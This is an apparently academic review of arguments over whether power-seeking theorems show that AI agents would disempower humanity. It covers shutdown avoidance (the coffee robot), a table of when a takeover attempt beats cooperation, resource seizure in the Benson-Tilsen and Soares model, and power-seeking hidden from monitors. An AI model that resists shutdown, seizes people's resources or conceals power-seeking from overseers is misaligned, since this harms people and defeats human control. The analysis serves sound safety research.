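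Guaranteed value and Li and Dennis's definition differ over power that the sailor has lent and can take back. Suppose she hires a pilot to steer but keeps a lever that returns the helm to her at once. Her guaranteed value is 3/4, because she can pull the lever at the start and steer herself. By this measure she loses nothing, which agrees with Pettit's verdict on the friend who keeps the key to the drinks cupboard. Li and Dennis's definition assumes that she carries on as usual and lets the pilot steer. If a single wrong turn would take her to her worst island before she could react, the pilot has a power of 1/2 over her. Guaranteed value includes everything she could do in response, so it captures at least part of the condition that was hardest to formalise, her control over the other agent's power.

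The objections to the republican definition also apply to both measures. Kramer's gentle giant lowers everyone's guaranteed value simply by being strong. The result also depends on which other agents the modeller treats as a single agent. Li and Dennis calculate power for one pair of agents at a time and average the results in larger teams, so their method might assign no power to two guards who could imprison someone only by acting together. A modeller could instead calculate what the sailor can guarantee against everyone else combined, but then hardly anyone could guarantee much, which was Simpson's objection to Pettit. To use Pettit's answer, the modeller would have to assume which groups can act together.

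## Do the theorems show that a power-seeking agent would disempower people?

The power-seeking theorems do not by themselves show that an agent would try to disempower people, which is harder to show than that it could. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), argues that AI systems with misaligned goals will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a large range of such goals. The theorems can look like a proof of this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), for example, cites Turner and colleagues for a formal statement of instrumental convergence. But Turner and colleagues proved only that most goals favour keeping options open, in a model where nobody else has goals or options to lose.

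### What the inference needs

An agent might disempower people because it competes with them for the same resources. If it runs on a town's only power station, it leaves less electricity for everyone else, whereas an agent with its own solar panels in a desert takes nothing from the town. An agent might also disempower people because they can obstruct it, for instance by switching it off. Whether it acts on either motive depends on whether removing people's control would serve its goals better than cooperating with them.

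These drawbacks matter even when goals are random. Suppose a fully patient agent can choose among nine final states if it cooperates with people. If it tries to take control and succeeds, it can choose among 99, including those nine. If it fails, people shut it down permanently. All rewards, including the one for being shut down, are independent and uniformly distributed. The table gives the share of goals for which trying to take control is the better choice. The last column assumes that cooperation allows the agent only one state instead of nine.

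| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Cooperation allows nine states | Cooperation allows one state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 55% |

If success is certain, the attempt only adds options, and the theorems predict the majority in both columns. They don't cover the other rows, because the futures that follow a risky attempt don't contain a relabelled copy of those available through cooperation. When the attempt has an even chance of success and cooperation allows nine states, cooperation is better for four goals in five. For about half of the remaining fifth, the attempt is better only because shutdown is better than all nine states. If cooperation allows just one state, the attempt is better for most goals even when its chance of success is one in ten. Whether an agent with random goals would make the attempt therefore depends on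 how much people let it do and how well they can defend themselves.

### Avoiding shutdown and seeking control

Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence combines two claims: that some things would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad thinks the second is much harder to establish. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks, and very few seek control over everyone. A prediction of catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue such things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

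His main objection to Turner and colleagues is that their results support a different claim. He explains this using Joe Carlsmith's argument in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith argues that powerful AI agents will become feasible by 2070, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith also argues that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans, that their power-seeking will scale up until humanity has lost all power, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

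A tendency to avoid shutdown helps with the scaling step because it answers the objection that people could switch off a system that was trying to disempower them. But this answer assumes that the system is already trying to do so. Thorstad calls this "premise shifting" because the theorems are supposed to show that agents would seek power over people, but instead show that agents with that aim would be hard to stop.

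This is largely right, though an agent doesn't need a hostile aim to have a reason to avoid shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. Thorstad accepts that the theorems would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw fully disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown. But the coffee robot could lock a door, fetch the coffee before anyone reaches the switch, or behave so well that nobody wants to press it. It would need control over everyone only if people were determined to stop it and nothing less would prevent them.

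### Power for any purpose

Turner and colleagues' conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense would support the prediction more directly. Thorstad considers two ways to derive it from the theorems. One is to argue that keeping options open requires as many resources as possible, both to pursue more options and to stop people from using those resources to close options off. He replies that an agent, like a person, can value keeping its options open without valuing it enough to cause a catastrophe.

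The other is to argue that the theorems show agents seeking power, and that seeking power is dangerous. But POWER only measures how well an agent can expect to achieve its goals. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that artificial agents would seek power in this sense, and points out that they could do so to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Whether an agent's success would disempower anyone depends on its goals, and the theorems make no assumption about those.

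The objection shows that the prediction doesn't follow from the theorems, but an agent with harmless goals could still disempower people. An agent devoted to saving whales would have a reason to stop whalers. An agent that wanted to benefit humanity might take control because it thought it could run things better. Arguing that disempowerment is unlikely requires evidence about the goals AI systems will actually have and what they would refuse to do to achieve those goals.

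Thorstad offers some evidence of this kind. He argues that slight misalignment would not be enough for a catastrophe, since a system that valued green tea a little too highly would already be misaligned. The system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the harm. He doubts that training will produce such systems, because language models already show a good grasp of morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an unacceptable plan, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do while pursuing a task.

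His remaining objections concern the counting of goals. If the number of available outcomes governed behaviour, designers could easily make agents safe by telling them about a large enough Dreamland. And although most permutations of an agent's values favour some crime, this is little evidence of how an agent that learned its values would behave. Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power and suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. The two disagree less about the mathematics than about whether it is reasonable to say we know nothing about future AI systems.

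### Would removing people keep options open?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) questions the inference even for agents whose desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who can care about her actions as well as their results. If she wants to calculate the digits of π, for example, she may not want to stop to turn people's atoms into something else. He proves that if Sia's desires are random, then in a single decision she is equally likely to prefer either of any two available acts to the other, even if one is exterminating humanity and the other is dancing.

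In a series of decisions, however, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, and all five are equally likely to be her favourite. She takes today's prize only if it is her favourite, so she waits with a probability of 4/5. He also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that leave less to chance.

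He doubts that any of these would lead Sia to eliminate people. A future without humanity might offer her fewer choices, because other agents who deliberate tend to force decisions on her. People could both threaten her desires and help satisfy them. A plan to eliminate them might also leave a lot to chance, since its result could depend on how they responded. A bias towards choices doesn't always protect Sia herself, either. If she can stop playing Russian roulette and live, or keep playing and get another choice each time she survives, the bias favours playing. And even if extermination were somewhat more likely than dancing the Macarena, both could be very unlikely.

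People make some outcomes possible for the agent, such as trade, conversation and games, and they prevent others. Their effect on the agent's POWER depends on whether they add more outcomes than they block. Gallow's point about forced decisions isn't enough to determine this. A chess opponent forces a player to make dozens of decisions, yet the player might have more control over the result if the opponent left.

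An optimal robot tends not to smash a vase straight away, because it couldn't undo the damage. Killing everyone is also irreversible, so an agent that only wanted to keep its options open would have a reason to let people live, at least while it could still act against them later. It would have less reason to avoid taking control of people, because it could usually hand control back. Its reason to let people live would be weaker if they could shut it down while it waited.

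### Three ways to lose power

Adam Bales asks what people would lose if AI systems gained a great deal of power. In Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, he distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

| Form | What happens to people | What could express it |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over them | No version of POWER, because none represents legitimacy |
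| Incapacitation | They lose the capacity to build a flourishing life | Each person's own POWER, averaged over goals that belong to such a life |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops | The POWER of humanity as a single agent |

Thorstad is right that the agent's POWER matches none of these, but a modeller who also defines POWER for people can come close to two of them. Incapacitation fits best because it concerns what people can do. The average over goals used to calculate a person's POWER must give most weight to goals such as having food, shelter and friends. With uniform rewards over all states, a person could lose all of these and still have the same POWER if she gained enough trivial options.

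Disenfranchisement is harder to express, because it concerns people as a group. Suppose 101 citizens vote between two futures, rewards are uniform, and each citizen expects the others to vote at random. A single vote then decides the result about 8% of the time, so each citizen has a POWER of about 0.513. If an AI system chose instead, with goals unrelated to theirs, each would have 0.5. Each citizen loses only 0.013, although together they lose all their influence. If the modeller treats the citizens as one agent, that agent's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Treating them this way measures the loss much better but assumes that they share a single goal.

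Domination requires the features that the sailor's case brought out, and in Bales's version the power must also be illegitimate. In his example, a basketball coach has power over the players because he decides how they train and who plays where, but he doesn't disempower them, because they consent and the arrangement serves their interests. Bales thinks AI systems would plausibly have illegitimate power in the republican sense as soon as they controlled crucial military and economic systems, so he concentrates on whether they would exercise it.

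The theorems don't show whether a power-seeking agent would disempower people, because they concern what an agent gains for itself. Power doesn't in general have a "dual nature", in which one party's gain is always another's loss, so a gain by AI systems need not disempower humans. For example, when Ann and Ben both want to meet at the same café, each can have the highest possible POWER at once. Bales concludes that AI systems could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical forms would require them to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

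### The case for expecting conflict

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the theorems. In a passage that Bales quotes, Carlsmith describes power as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Examples are money and control over computers or energy. One agent's gain is more likely to be another's loss with this kind of power than with POWER, because a power station that one agent controls is usually not available to another. Carlsmith infers that a system pursuing problematic objectives in unintended ways will generally have an incentive, "other things equal", to gain and maintain power. Gallow's example shows why that qualification matters. He says that a billion dollars might help him, but the time it would take and the chance of failure make him unlikely to try to become a billionaire.

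Turner made a stronger claim in 2020, the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It says that goals not aligned with ours tend to have optimal policies that lead to catastrophe, because those goals create incentives to gain power. He thought of a catastrophe for someone as the destruction of her ability to get what she wants. The conjecture therefore concerns at least two agents, and it would supply the link missing from the theorems between an agent seeking power and people losing it. Turner did not prove it. His later result with Stavrianos relates one player's POWER to another's, but only when their interests are directly opposed.

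A model that represents resources explicitly comes closer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent has a pool of resources and decides how much to use in each region. What it can do there depends on the resources it sends, and its actions can consume resources or produce new ones. Its utility is a sum over the final states of the regions:

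U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term in the sum is the same for every state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that preserves all the resources it draws on and produces at least one new one. Building solar panels is roughly like this, because they eventually return the energy that went into them. If the agent's plan takes nothing from a region to which it is indifferent, it can add a cheap lunch there without losing utility, provided that the rest of the plan leaves the necessary resources free. If its best possible plan needs the additional resources, it also has a reason to take them.

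If people live in such a region, the agent has a reason to reshape it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that people may not be safe even if the agent does care about the state of their region, because the resources there could be worth more to it elsewhere. Unlike an MDP whose states have no parts, their model can describe why an agent would take something people are using.

They also predict that intelligent agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than taking resources by force. However, the model has no second agent. People can appear only in the rules for their region, so trade and robbery are two actions with different yields. If trading with the inhabitants would bring in 30 units of metal over ten years, and seizing their mine would bring in 40, an agent that only needs metal seizes the mine. The calculation doesn't include what the inhabitants would gain from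 trade or lose from robbery.

The model also makes it easy for the agent to use force. What happens in each region depends only on that region's state and what the agent does there, and one region can affect another only through the agent's resources. People in a region can destroy what the agent sends there, but they cannot reach the rest of its resources, warn people elsewhere or switch it off. The agent acts in all regions at once, so attacking one doesn't take time away from its other projects. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that independent regions are not entirely realistic. Their argument is therefore strongest for an agent so powerful that people's resistance hardly affects it.

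### Near-absolute power

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He sees some truth in the idea that agents with most goals would pursue power. But because an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, the theorems may predict little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to total control.

Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. An agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than this, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. He expects most such agents to find it tempting unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. Both conditions appear in the table of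 takeover attempts, where fewer goals favour an attempt if cooperation already offers nine outcomes or if the attempt is likely to fail.

How an agent's power would affect everyone else depends on why the agent gets its way. In the pizza example, each of the deferential friends has absolute power over the order, and none of them loses anything as a result. But suppose an AI system could bring about each possible outcome with a probability of at least 0.99, whatever anyone else did. Nobody else could then guarantee any particular outcome with a probability above 0.01, because the system could always choose a different one. By Oberman's measure, each person could guarantee herself little more than the value of her worst outcome.

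This would be true even if the system gave people everything they wanted. They might live well and choose their own work and friends, so they would not be incapacitated in Bales's sense. But like the slave of the kindly master, they would have these choices only as long as the system allowed it. They couldn't take its power back, because it would have that power whatever they did. Near-absolute power of this kind is therefore domination of everyone else in the republican sense, regardless of the system's goals.

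When two agents want incompatible outcomes, they can't both have the power to guarantee the outcome they want. Each therefore has a reason to stop the other from gaining that power, including when the other is a person. Tarsney finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous among agents who want different things and won't defer to each other, since one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. He calls for formal work on when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

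Even then, a prediction of catastrophe would need two further premises, which Tarsney lists. The first is that developers can't be confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out. The second is that a superhuman agent that values power would be catastrophically dangerous. The danger could come from the loss of human control itself, from what the agent did with its power, or from how it gained that power. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument and is unsure how hard alignment will be, but he notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

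### Reward functions and the goals of trained systems

Turner later warned against treating reward functions as an AI system's goals, which affects an earlier step in the inference. If developers reward a robot whenever it delivers coffee, training makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely. The robot might come to pursue deliveries or the approval of the person who drinks the coffee, or it might acquire habits that don't amount to a goal. We can't tell which of these will happen from knowing which policy would be optimal for the reward function.

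If training does produce a system that pursues goals and plans well, the mathematics still applies to those goals, wherever they came from. Tarsney's version is about utility functions, not rewards. But a result that holds for most possible reward functions may not hold for most of the goals that training might produce. To find out whether it does, we would need to know how training turns rewards into goals. Krakovna and Kramar solve part of this problem by considering only goals that fit a system's training, but they still assume a random choice among those goals.

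Training could also produce power-seeking without making reward the system's goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that power-seeking often leads to useful results, which developers then reward. If they penalise the cases they notice, they may inadvertently reward a system for seeking power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring it. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. This route to power-seeking doesn't depend on how many reward functions favour keeping options open, and researchers can test it on real systems.
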